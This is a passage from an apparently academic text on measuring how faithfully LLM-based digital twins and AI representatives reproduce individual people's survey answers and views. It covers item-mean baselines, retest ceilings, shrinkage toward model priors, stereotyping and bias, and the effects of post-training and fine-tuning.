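On this question the item mean reaches 98% of retest accuracy. Knowing everything that can be learned about the individuals would raise accuracy by only six points, from 84% to 90%. If people's two answers correlated less than 0.5, the item mean would predict their later answers better than their own earlier answers do, and its ratio would exceed 100%. A model that had learned people's stable views would also do better than the retest, because the earlier answers contain noise, so retest accuracy is not an upper limit.

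Correlations can have the same weakness. If a researcher correlates all of one person's answers with the model's, the correlation will be high whenever the model correctly predicts which questions get high answers from nearly everybody. This may explain an odd personality result in the study by Park and colleagues. Simulations given only demographics correlated 0.73 with participants' trait scores, yet their average error, 0.65 points on a five-point scale, was no smaller than the error from giving everyone the sample's average scores.

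A more informative measure is how much of the gap between an uninformed guess and the retest a model closes. On the General Social Survey, the guess scored 59.3% and the retest 79.5%. Demographic prompts closed about a twentieth of this gap, interviews half, and interviews with survey answers two thirds. The model therefore learned something about individuals from the longer personas, which the ratios of 87% and 92% could not have established. In five economic games played for real money, the model learned nothing useful. With the fullest persona, its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice and 0.21 for the retest.

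### Item means and deviations

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, made this comparison across four datasets. They split each answer into the item mean and the person's *deviation*, the difference between her answer and the item mean. If the average answer to a question about the social media ban is 60 and the parent answers 85, her deviation is +25. They then distinguish three levels of fidelity, each of which includes the one before:

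- *Item-mean fidelity* requires the average prediction for each question to match the average human answer.
- *Distributional fidelity* requires the predictions to spread around that average as widely as human answers do, and with the same shape.
- *Individual fidelity* requires each person's predicted deviation to match her actual deviation.

Shuffling a question's predictions among the participants leaves the first two levels intact but destroys the third. This is the same swap that Ben's and Carla's representatives made, on a larger scale.

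Few researchers test the third level. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, of which 52 used models in place of people and reported data on how well this worked. By the review's criteria, 35 of the 52 tested only item-mean fidelity, 11 tested distributional fidelity, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers.

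The four datasets are the 19-study test in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Twin-2K-500, the predictions that Argyle and colleagues made with GPT-3 for participants in a 2016 American election survey, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. For SocSci210, the researchers took a model that others had fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments and tested it on the remaining 40. They kept questions with ordered answers and fixed endpoints, and converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

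Write *z* for a person's answer to a question, *ẑ* for the model's prediction and *z̄* for the item mean. The actual deviation is *d* = *z* − *z̄* and the predicted deviation is *d̂* = *ẑ* − *z̄*. Their main measure is

de-meaned R² = (correlation between *d* and *d̂*)²,

computed over all pairs of a person and a question. It is 0 if the predicted deviations have no linear relation to the real ones and 1 if they line up perfectly.

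| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the item mean | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19-study test | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| 2016 election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, held-out experiments | fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The definition of accuracy varies between datasets, so accuracies are comparable only within a row. In every row, the item mean, computed from other participants' answers, is more accurate than the model. On Twin-2K-500, the item mean reaches 92.6% of retest accuracy and the digital twins reach 89.0%. Ahn and colleagues call such models "item-mean surrogates".

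This also explains the two opposite conclusions. Toubia and colleagues measured accuracy, and their twins seemed to do well. The 19-study test used the same twins but computed a separate correlation for each question across the people who answered it. Predicting the item mean can't raise that correlation, which averaged only about 0.2.

A de-meaned R² of 4.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21. In the example with a standard deviation of 20, using that much information optimally would reduce the average error from 16.0 points to 15.6.

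Comparing a model with the item mean is fair when the purpose is to show what score a predictor gets with no information about the individual. The item mean does, however, use other people's answers to the same question. Someone who turns to digital twins usually has no such answers, and a model that roughly reproduces the averages may be valuable to that person.

De-meaned R² subtracts the human average from the model's predictions, so a model also loses points for getting the averages wrong. When Ahn and colleagues subtracted the model's own averages instead, the figure for the 19-study test rose from 4.4% to 5.7%. But the measure doesn't penalize a model for getting the overall size of people's deviations from the average wrong, because it is based on a correlation. A model that predicted every deviation at a tenth of its true size could still score 100%.

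The twins do contain a small amount of information about the people they represent. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions in the 19-study test to another participant in the same study, repeating this 10,000 times, de-meaned R² fell from 4.4% to at most 0.036%.

### Stable signal and noise

A low de-meaned R² might only mean that people answer inconsistently. Checking this requires at least two answers from each person to the same question. Twin-2K-500 has these for 49 suitable questions, collected about four weeks apart.

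If a deviation is the sum of a *stable signal* with variance *S*, which is the same on both occasions, and noise with variance *N*, which is new each time, then the correlation between the two answers is *S* / (*S* + *N*), because they share only the stable signal. This correlation was 0.612, so stable signal accounts for 61.2% of the variance in deviations and noise for the other 38.8%. Because the noise is unpredictable, the highest expected de-meaned R² for any predictor is 61.2%. The twins' R² of 5.3% is about 9% of that maximum.

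Ahn and colleagues then divided the stable signal in two. The *person signal* is someone's tendency to answer higher or lower than others across all questions. The *person-by-item signal* is the rest of the stable deviation, which is specific to one question. Suppose the parent would answer 80 on average if asked about the ban many times, and the item mean is 60. If she answers 3 points higher than other people across all questions, 3 of her 20 points above the item mean are person signal and the other 17 are person-by-item signal. If she answers 86 today, the extra 6 points are noise.

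The shares come from a statistical model with separate terms for the person, the question, the occasion and their combinations. The person signal accounted for 6.4% of the variance in deviations, and the person-by-item signal for 54.8%. This is important for AI representatives because a vote is about one particular question. The parent's representative has to know what she thinks about this ban, and knowing that she tends to give high answers helps very little with that.

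The digital twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. Participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, short of 100% because those answers contain noise too. A rough calculation from the shares above gives 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or about 59%, where 37.5 is the share of noise specific to single answers. A representative normally can't use earlier answers, because it must answer questions the person hasn't faced. The 58% still shows that there is a large, predictable signal for a better model to find.

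Participants in the 19-study test answered each question only once. If their answers were as stable as those in Twin-2K-500, the twins recovered 9% of the person-by-item signal in this test too.

The average is a tenth, but results differed greatly between questions. On ten questions about people's own support for various policies, the twins recovered 13.4 points of a person-by-item signal worth 55.7, roughly a quarter. On 29 questions from other tasks, such as judgements about risk, they recovered almost nothing, 0.4 points out of 49.7. This is somewhat encouraging for AI representatives, which would mostly face questions about policy. People's views on different policies tend to go together, so a persona that includes party and ideology is probably more useful for predicting a policy vote than a gamble. Still, ten questions in one country are limited evidence, and the twins missed about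 three quarters of what was distinctive about people's policy views.

### Richer personas, other models and fine-tuning

Ahn and colleagues also tested some obvious ways to improve the predictions. In the 19-study test, GPT-4.1 had a de-meaned R² of 0.1% with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record of a person's earlier answers. Even with hundreds of answers, it remained far below the ceiling. Telling the model to reason step by step didn't raise the figure further. Neither did using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored between 2.2% and 3.4%. The results don't cover the stronger models released since.

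For two of the datasets, other researchers had released a fine-tuned model alongside the original, and in both cases the fine-tuned model recovered less of the person-by-item signal. In the 19-study test, they had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers. The typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. It had learned to vary its answers almost as much as people do, without learning which person gives which answer. The typical distance between its averages and the human item means also grew, from 8.6 points to 20.3. In Twin-2K-500, light fine-tuning of GPT-4.1-mini on 500 people's records reduced recovery from 5.7 points to 0.5.

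A different problem appears in SocSci210, where the gains from training did not carry over to new experiments. A model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on the experiments in its training data but only 0.7% on the 40 it had not seen. A second version, trained to prefer real responses over alternatives, scored 3.7% and 1.8%. GPT-4o-mini, without any such training, scored 1.5% and 1.8%.

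Fine-tuning can still improve accuracy. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. On people it had not seen, its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than any prompted model in their study. Here too, the training covered the questions in the test. A representative on a platform such as Habermolt would often face questions that nobody had been asked before.

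### Missing information or unused information

When a digital twin misses most of the person-by-item signal, the persona may lack the relevant information, or the model may fail to use information that is there. These problems need different remedies. If the parent's notes contain nothing about children and phones, her agent has to ask her more questions. If the notes do cover the topic but the model ignores them, more questions would not help much, and the developer needs a better model.

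Ahn and colleagues give a partial answer with a *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of many variables while keeping the weights small. For each question, they trained the regression to predict deviations, using the same records used to build the personas as inputs, and tested it on people outside the training data. Its de-meaned R² was 9.0% in the 19-study test and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 4.4% and 5.3% for the language models.

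The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much information as the models extracted. The regression had an advantage, because it was fitted to data on how other people's answers to the same question related to their records, while a language model has to rely on general knowledge for those relations. For this reason, Ahn and colleagues treat the regression as a reference point, not a competitor.

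Most of the gap remains unexplained, since even the regression's 15.4% is only a quarter of the 61.2% ceiling. The information needed to close the other 46 points may be missing from the records, or it may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't capture. Ahn and colleagues don't determine which, and their result on policy questions doesn't settle it, because the records may contain more about politics or the model may be better at interpreting political information.

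Studies with other personas and questions have found much better results. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey that asks about work, family, household equipment and how people spend their time. They tested the twins on 183 held-out questions, using 60 combinations of model, persona length and prompt. In the best combination, the correlation across people on each question averaged 0.59, about three times the figure in the 19-study test. Choosing the best of 60 inflates the result slightly, but not enough to explain the gap.

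The most likely explanation is that the German questions were closer to what the personas contained. The longest personas included hundreds of answers from the same survey, so for a held-out question about someone's household, the prompt would often have included the answer to a similar question. Park and colleagues checked for this kind of overlap and found that, for about one in ten of their survey questions, a participant's interview already stated the answer, although nobody had asked that question. For about four in ten, the interview gave some basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

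A fidelity score therefore depends on the combination of persona and questions as much as on the model. With the same model, the parent's agent might represent her views well on the social media ban after an interview about her children, but badly on a new bus lane. Newer models may also explain part of the better results, but we can't separate the two explanations by comparing these studies because their models, personas and questions all differ.

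### Questionnaire structure and conversation

Psychologists have standards for deciding whether a questionnaire measures what it should. Zhang and Ma (2026) applied them to digital twins in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They asked whether the twins' answers reflect underlying traits such as extraversion in the same way people's answers do, and whether the resulting trait scores relate to other characteristics as they do in people.

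On the Twin-2K-500 tasks, the six models tested were between 67.8% and 72.0% accurate. Correlations were medium to large across one person's answers, but mostly below 0.3 across people on one question. For about half the tasks, the correlations across people were within the range that random answers would produce. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in a different set of models.

They then had models fill in a personality questionnaire with varying amounts of information about each person, and tested for *metric invariance*, which holds if each question is as strongly related to its trait among the twins as among the people. No combination of model and persona passed. The strength of this relationship differed significantly for more than half the questions, often because it was stronger among the twins. A generally anxious person may be calm about some things, and these exceptions are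 part of her person-by-item signal, but her twin is more likely to give anxious answers throughout.

If twins fail a test of metric invariance, a researcher can't interpret a twin's personality score as she would a person's. The test is less informative about representation, because metric invariance is a property of the whole group of twins, and the result would be the same if every twin were assigned to the wrong person. Failing the test also doesn't show that the parent's agent would vote wrongly on the ban. Zhang and Ma found a similar difference between matching a group and matching its members. When they adjusted the twins' answers to fit the human distribution, the correlations with individual people consistently fell.

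Conversational tests rely on human judges. In the Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues, the judge and a human imitator both know the real person, while an AI imitator has records of that person. The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three people, and the participants paid attention to writing style, signs of personality and biographical facts. The researchers then built their system around these signals and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues of the researcher it imitated.

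The judges guessed correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. This doesn't show that the system passed, because judges could still be catching it four times out of five.

More rounds would not make the game a test of someone's opinions, because the rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the invented emergency under discussion. The imitator may never need to know what the person thinks about anything else. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a related test, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances ranked candidate replies by how likely they were to come from the real person. Fine-tuning did better at everyday chat style, while methods that search a person's records did better on opinions and preferences, so a system could evidently be good at one and poor at the other. Current methods were also far more convincing to strangers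 than to acquaintances, which is a concern for public platforms, where most people who read an agent's contributions have never met its user.

Conversation reveals some things that a questionnaire misses, such as how a person reacts to a suggestion she didn't expect. The game would come closer to testing representation if the players discussed a real decision and the imitator had to vote on it. The researchers could then compare that vote with one the real person had recorded beforehand.

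### What a claim of faithfulness should report

A claim that a model speaks faithfully for particular people needs at least the following evidence:

- *The score of the item mean on the same questions.* Researchers should compute it from other participants' answers, so that a person's own answer doesn't leak into her prediction. For questions with unordered options, the most common answer takes its place.
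- *The correlation across people, separately for each question.* An average is not enough, since a model may do fairly well on policies and learn nothing about people's attitudes to risk.
- *A retest ceiling.* The same people should answer the same questions twice, and the report should state how far apart. Over a longer interval, more of what counts as noise will be real changes of mind. The ceiling should apply to deviations, because dividing one accuracy by another makes almost any predictor look good.
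- *A shuffling test.* If the score barely falls when the predictions go to the wrong people, the model knows little about individuals. A stricter version would shuffle only among people with the same demographic profile, which would show whether the model knows the parent or only parents like her.
- *A measure of outcomes.* Researchers should run the decision mechanism with the people's own contributions and again with their representatives', replacing people one at a time and all together. The other four measures treat errors alike whether or not they affect the decision. A model that always put people on the correct side of a question, but misjudged how strongly they felt, would do no harm in a yes-or-no vote and could badly distort an average.

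## Why a description in the prompt may not be enough

The simplest way to build a representative is to put what one knows about a person in the prompt and leave the model's weights alone. There is an argument that this will often fail, even when the information is accurate:

1. A persona leaves most questions about a person open.
2. The model fills the gap with what it expects of people in general, or of people of that kind.
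3. These expectations are biased, or more uniform than people's real views.
4. The representative's answers therefore drift away from the person.

The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

### What a persona leaves open

Suppose the parent's agent has interviewed her about teenagers and phones, and a discussion opens on whether schools should put cameras in corridors. The interview notes don't mention cameras. They may still help, since someone who worries about the state's power over teenagers might also dislike cameras, but anyone using them could only guess her view.

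In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, the current version of the 19-study test of digital twins, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) estimated how good such guesses can get. For each new question, they trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on the existing records of up to 650 participants and those participants' answers to the question. They then used it to predict other participants' answers from their records. Even with 650 people in the training data, the predictions correlated less than 0.29 with the real answers on average, or about 8% of the variation between people. Some of the remaining variation is noise, and the method may have missed some information in the records, but the answers to two and a half hours of questions evidently left much about people's new answers undetermined. The ridge regression in the study by Ahn and colleagues supports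 the same conclusion.

The language model did fairly well by comparison. Without seeing anyone's answer to the new question, it matched the correlation XGBoost reached with about 180 people's answers and the accuracy XGBoost reached with about 75.

The twins built from the German Socio-Economic Panel are the best counterexample. Kinzinger and Hartmann tried personas of five lengths, from 38 demographic facts to 766 answers. Averaged over their models and prompts, the longest personas raised the correlation across people by 0.22 compared with demographics alone. In the best combination of model and prompt, it rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The extra answers also helped on questions where a generic guess fails. In one configuration, they raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the third of questions that were hardest for the model without a persona, and by 2.2 points on the easiest third. Adding the most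 divisive questions first made no detectable difference compared with choosing them at random, so the amount of information seems to have mattered more than the selection.

A persona therefore leaves most questions open if it contains only demographics, or if nothing in it is closely related to the new question. This is much less true of a long record that covers related questions, as the German personas often did. Park and colleagues found that interviews can also provide more information than demographics, and an interviewer who knows what the vote will be about can ask about it directly.

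### How the model fills the gap

A *base model* is a language model that has finished pretraining and had no post-training. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, describes it as a mixture of the voices of the many people who wrote its training text. In simplified notation,

P(answer | persona) = Σ P(answer | speaker) P(speaker | persona), summed over all possible speakers.

The model's prediction averages the answers of everyone who might fit the persona, giving more weight to those who fit it better. If the parent's notes would fit a thousand people equally well, and half of them want cameras, a perfect base model would give "yes" a probability of one half, even if she firmly opposes them. The model would not be making a mistake, because the notes only support a prediction about people like her.

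Peng and colleagues describe something similar in Bayesian terms. A model has a *prior*, meaning what it expects before it reads the persona. The persona moves the answer from there towards the person, but not far enough. We can write this *shrinkage toward the prior* as

expected answer = λ × the person's view + (1 − λ) × the model's prior.

- The *expected answer* is the average answer the representative would give over many runs.
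- The *person's view* is her own stable answer to the question, on the same scale.
- The *model's prior* is the average answer it would give without knowing her as an individual. An empty persona reveals its prior for people in general, and a persona with only her demographics reveals its prior for people of her kind.
- λ (lambda) is the weight on the person, between 0 and 1. It differs between questions. It should be close to 1 if her notes answer the question outright and close to 0 if they contain nothing relevant.

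Suppose the parent's support for the social media ban is 85 out of 100, the model's prior is 60 and λ is 0.4. Her agent's expressed support will average 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 60 = 70, which is 15 points too low. For a parent whose support is 62, the same agent would be off by about one point. In general, the error is (1 − λ) × (prior − view), so it is largest for people whose views are furthest from the prior.

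If the prior equals the average human view, these errors cancel across the group. If the prior is 10 points too high and λ is 0.4 for everyone, the group's estimated average is 6 points too high, no matter how many people take part.

A narrow spread of predictions is, on its own, poor evidence that a model has ignored a persona. Someone who knows little about a person should guess near the average, because bolder guesses tend to be wrong by more. If predictions correlate 0.2 with people's answers, squared error is lowest when the predictions spread only a fifth as widely as the answers. In the 19-study test, the typical spread was 63% of the human spread, according to Ahn and colleagues. The twins therefore varied less than people do, but much more than the accuracy of their predictions justified.

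The formula also can't explain all the errors. If the prior and λ were the same for everybody, the representatives' answers would be less spread out than people's views but in the same order, and the correlation across people would be perfect apart from noise. A correlation of 0.2 means there are other errors too. The prior may differ between people in ways that don't match their views, as a stereotype does, or the model may misread the persona.

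### The 19-study test

Between April and June 2025, 1,784 Americans who had already answered the Twin-2K-500 questions took part in one or more of 19 new studies, on subjects from online privacy to hiring by algorithm. Peng and colleagues put each person's full record, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt of GPT-4.1 and asked the model the questions from the new studies. They also tested the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, including party and ideology, and with an empty persona.

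| Basis of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Full record | 74.8% | 0.197 |

The full record gave no significant gain in accuracy over demographics, though it improved the correlation. (The empty persona's correlation is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.) For one question about feeling a lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%, which means the twins became much better at ranking people but hardly any better at giving their actual answers.

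Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and named five distortions. This analysis was exploratory, and the evidence is better for some distortions than for others.

*Insufficient individuation* means that the twins stay too close to the model's default. Their answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 17.5% of the scale away from the empty persona's answer and 25.2% away from the person's. The empty persona's answer was 26.6% away from the person's, so adding the record changed the answers a lot but brought them only 1.4 percentage points closer to the person's. Random variation between runs probably accounts for some of this movement, but the persona clearly had an effect, mostly not in the person's direction.

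*Stereotyping* may explain the twins' answers. The answers of a twin given a person's full record differed by only 13.2% of the scale from those of a twin given only that person's demographics. For example, a woman's twin may answer as a typical woman of her age and party would, despite having hundreds of her own answers in the prompt. This comparison is only suggestive, because two sets of answers from the same model will also share the model's other tendencies. The earlier result from Suchecki and Florès is more direct, since their synthetic respondents' answers correlated about twice as strongly with the typical answer for a profile as with the actual person's.

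*Representation bias* means that some people's twins are more accurate than others'. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the training text contains more from some of these groups. The result for political moderates may have a simpler explanation. If they tend to choose answers near the middle of the scale, a guess near the middle will be close.

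*Ideological biases* shift many twins' answers in the same direction. Compared with the people they represented, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, found targeted advertising less intrusive, trusted other people more and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They also rated creative ideas lower because they came from humans. This distortion worries me more in a vote than in any single answer, because if a thousand representatives lean the same way, their errors won't cancel out.

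*Hyper-rationality* is the tendency to know too much and reason too well. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge where the participants made mistakes. They also failed to reproduce some well-known human inconsistencies. For example, people tend to stay with a preselected option. The twins did not do this in a newly designed experiment but did it strongly in a classic one, presumably because the model's training text included the published result. A test that reuses famous experiments can therefore make a twin look more human than it is.

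The average hides large differences between topics. Correlations were higher for questions about personality, conflict and people's dealings with technology, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. This seems to conflict with Ahn and colleagues, who found that twins did best on questions about support for policies. But the two studies grouped different questions. What a persona records about party and ideology is more closely related to a question about a carbon tax than to one about how someone judges a political donor. This suggests that "politics" is too broad a category for evaluating AI representatives, and that anyone deploying them should test them on the kind of question on which they will vote.

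### Too uniform, or just wrong

The German twins are again the main counterevidence. Averaged over prompts and persona lengths, the spread of answers was 99% of the human spread for Qwen 3, 88% for Gemma 4 and 107% for Ministral 3. Prompted models evidently don't always give overly uniform answers. The correlations were also fairly high, which matters because a model can match the human spread without matching individual people's answers.

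The evidence of bias is harder to dismiss. In the 19-study test, the average twin answer differed significantly from the average human answer on 105 of 164 outcomes. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports a "blue-shift", in which richer persona descriptions made simulated outcomes more progressive. Model-written description is a more likely cause than a person's own words, which would be unlikely to have this effect whatever her politics. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite earlier work in which bias grew as personas included more model-written text. On Habermolt, an agent writes the notes about its user, so a slight bias in the wording of each note could add up, and the parent might still approve every line.

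### When the model has the right profile

If missing information were the whole problem, a model given the relevant facts about a person should represent her well. Di Cursi and colleagues tested this with data from 125 people who had shared their Facebook posts and personality scores with researchers. The rest of the study used the posts, but one condition gave each model only a person's true scores on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model then had to answer a 60-item questionnaire, with 12 items for each trait, in a way that matched those scores.

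The prompt in this test nearly supplies the answers. A model told that someone scores 4.6 out of 5 on extraversion has to agree strongly with most of the statements about being outgoing. GPT-4 managed this for extraversion and neuroticism, with smaller errors than a random draw from the population for low, middle and high scorers. It was less consistent on the other three traits. Three small open models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) often did well for people with middling scores on a trait, but lost much of their advantage over generic guesses for people with low scores, high scores or both.

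This is the clearest evidence that a model can have the right information and still drift back towards the average. But the models are old, and three of them are tiny by current standards. GPT-4 was by far the largest and did best, so newer models might pass easily. Passing would also be limited evidence of faithfulness, because the score for a trait averages 12 answers. A model could get that average right without predicting which parties a particular extravert avoids. Such exceptions are the person-by-item signal, which a trait profile doesn't contain.

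When the models worked from posts, the average error was again misleading. With one prompt format, GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for a random draw from the population. But the error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and about 0.2 for the most open quarter. Most people in the sample scored high on openness, so a model that treats everyone as open-minded can have a low average error.

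### Post-training as a possible cause

Developers had post-trained all the models in these tests to be helpful assistants rather than to sound like a tired parent. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate a huge range of characters during pretraining, because it has to predict what all sorts of people would write next. Post-training then refines one of them, "the Assistant". On this view, the parent's agent is the Assistant playing the parent, and some of the Assistant's own manner and opinions may come through. Marks and colleagues don't discuss digital twins, and their view could also support optimism. They argue that post-training mostly changes which character appears and leaves the model's underlying concepts in place, so a good prompt might still bring out the other characters.

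Kang is more pessimistic about assistants. He argues that much of the reported failure of simulated people comes from telling an assistant to play a role, and that researchers should use base models instead.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest test. The researchers assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was a real word. The researchers scored a model on each response as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. A lower score is better because it means the model gave the person's response a higher probability.

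Base models scored better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small, since by a common convention even 0.2 counts as small. The gap seems to be growing, though. For instruction-following Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

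Binz and colleagues found that a post-trained model's most likely answer matches the human response less often than the base model's does, so the scoring method alone can't explain the gap. Post-trained models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, and −log *p* penalizes this heavily whenever a person does something else. But that penalty would not make the model's most likely answer match less often.

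They also added personas, in the form of a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The effect was practically zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was no better in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. Base models gained nothing either, which is the result hardest to reconcile with Kang's position. Post-training may affect a model's picture of people in general, but avoiding it didn't help the model use a description of one person.

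I would not conclude from this that personas are useless for predicting opinions, because someone's nationality barely helps predict whether she will take "bunkpunk" for a word. The transcripts also contain the participant's earlier responses in the same session, which may already provide most of what the persona could add. A fairer test for AI representatives would be to give a base model and its post-trained version the same interviews and compare their predictions of the interviewees' votes.

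Kang's own results concern populations. He had base models write life stories in response to prompts such as "Tell me about yourself", and matched the stories to survey participants by demographics. Models that continued from these backstories matched the real distribution of opinions more closely than models with conventional personas. But each story describes an invented person who shares a participant's demographics, such as age and education. It can't contain anything about the parent beyond what her demographics imply, and its vivid details might make this easy to forget.

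Further training can also make a model more like people in general, without necessarily making it better at simulating a particular person. Centaur is a Llama model that researchers fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller version of Psych-201. On tasks outside its training, it predicted human responses better than the original model, by 0.28 standard deviations. But when Peng and colleagues used Centaur for digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the cause may be its older Llama base or the format of their questions.

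### Unusual people and long discussions

The shrinkage formula implies that agents will be less faithful to people whose traits rarely go together. Suppose that Carla votes for a conservative party and wants higher taxes to pay for school counsellors. If her notes record both facts, her agent only has to repeat them. But if it has to vote on free school meals, which her notes don't cover, the model can treat her either as a conservative with one exception or as someone who cares about services for children and votes conservative for other reasons. Its prior for conservatives favours the first reading, which may well be wrong.

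The results for people at the ends of a personality trait, and for those without moderate views, are consistent with this worry. They don't test it directly, since someone can be extreme on one trait and otherwise typical. A direct test would compare people with common and rare combinations of traits, using personas of equal length.

Long discussions pose a different problem, because the other participants' arguments pile up while the parent's notes stay the same length, so her views become a smaller part of what the model reads. An agent might begin by opposing cameras as she would and end as an agreeable assistant that sees merit on all sides. Neither the 19-study test nor the German study could detect this, because the twins answered survey questions without any debate. A platform could check by asking an agent the same question privately before and after a discussion. The parent might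 have changed her mind too, so the platform would need to compare the agents' changes with those of people who heard the same arguments.

### What more information could cure

More information should help when the persona doesn't cover the topic. Such a gap is probably the most common failure for an agent that works from a short interview, and it is the easiest to fix. The benefits eventually level off. In the German study, most of the gain came from the second and third quarters of the added answers, and the last quarter raised the correlation by only about 0.006 on average.

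Some losses come from the way a developer presents the information. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared a written summary of each person's answers with the raw questions and answers. The raw version improved accuracy by 7.2 points for Ministral 3, 6.2 for Gemma 4 and 0.8 for Qwen 3, though the last difference could be due to chance. It barely changed the correlations. One participant chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others distract her. Her summary read that she does not react annoyed, which is true but omits how strongly she rejected the statement. An agent that keeps prose notes can lose the same kind of detail. But in the 19-study test, a summary a tenth as long as the full record did about equally well. That summary kept numerical scores and showed how each person compared with others.

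Better models may make better use of the same persona. In the German study, letting a model reason before it answered raised the correlation by 0.07 for Qwen 3 and 0.04 for Gemma 4, but made no difference for Ministral 3. In the 19-study test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro brought no overall gain. The stronger models released since then are skilled at long documents, which should help them find the relevant passage in an interview. It is less clear whether this skill will keep them from filling the remaining gaps with their own assumptions.

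Information about a person can only partly correct bias in those expectations. If the parent says what she thinks about hiring by algorithm, her agent no longer has to rely on the model's default answer. But she can't be asked about everything, and the bias remains on all the questions she never discussed. A developer who has human answers to similar questions could measure the bias and correct for it, which requires data about other people rather than more data about her.

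Hyper-rationality looks the hardest to correct through the prompt. The full records included each person's answers, right and wrong, to 85 questions on cognitive ability, yet the twins still tended to know the right answers. The model had plenty of evidence of what the person didn't know, but using it would have meant giving wrong answers. Post-training rewards correct ones, so a longer description seems unlikely to be enough.

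## Fine-tuning a model to speak for a person

Prompting leaves in place the habits a model acquired in its developer's post-training. Fine-tuning changes them, either by training the model to imitate what real people said or by rewarding responses that a scorer rates highly. Both methods have improved how well models play a person, but it is harder to establish how much of the improvement is specific to that person rather than to people in general.

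### Learning from a person's own words

*Imitation training* starts from a record of what people did. Suppose an AI mediator once wrote a draft statement for the school association, "Phones should stay in lockers during lessons", and the parent replied, "Fine, but only if children can ring home in an emergency." Her reply becomes a training example as follows:

1. The model reads the context, which here is the question and the draft.
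2. It reads her persona, for instance what she wrote about two other questions.
3. The training program takes her actual reply as the target and checks what probability the model gave to each token of it.
4. The program changes the weights slightly, so that the model would have given her reply a higher probability.
5. It repeats this with thousands of other people's replies.

Write *x* for the context, *s* for the persona, *u* for the person's actual words and π for the model. Training lowers the *loss*, which is the average over all examples of

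−log π(*u* | *x*, *s*).

Given unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss would be one that makes full use of the persona, so the objective is sound in principle. But training can remove most of the loss before the model learns to tell one person from another.

Suppose that 50% of replies to drafts simply agree, 30% agree with a condition and 20% disagree. A model without fine-tuning might write a news article or another question instead of a reply, so it might give each kind of reply a probability of only 0.02, for a loss of −ln 0.02, or 3.91. If it learns the three percentages but ignores the persona, its average loss falls to 1.03. If it could predict each person's kind of reply with certainty, its loss would be 0. The model can therefore make 74% of the possible improvement without learning how individuals differ.

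The average is also easier to learn. Every example in the data pushes the weights towards it, while only some examples teach the model that people with notes like the parent's tend to add conditions. How much the persona can contribute is limited too. If H stands for the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets, the persona can lower the loss by at most

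H(*u* | *x*) − H(*u* | *x*, *s*).

With a thin persona this difference is small, and a model that ignores the persona loses very little.

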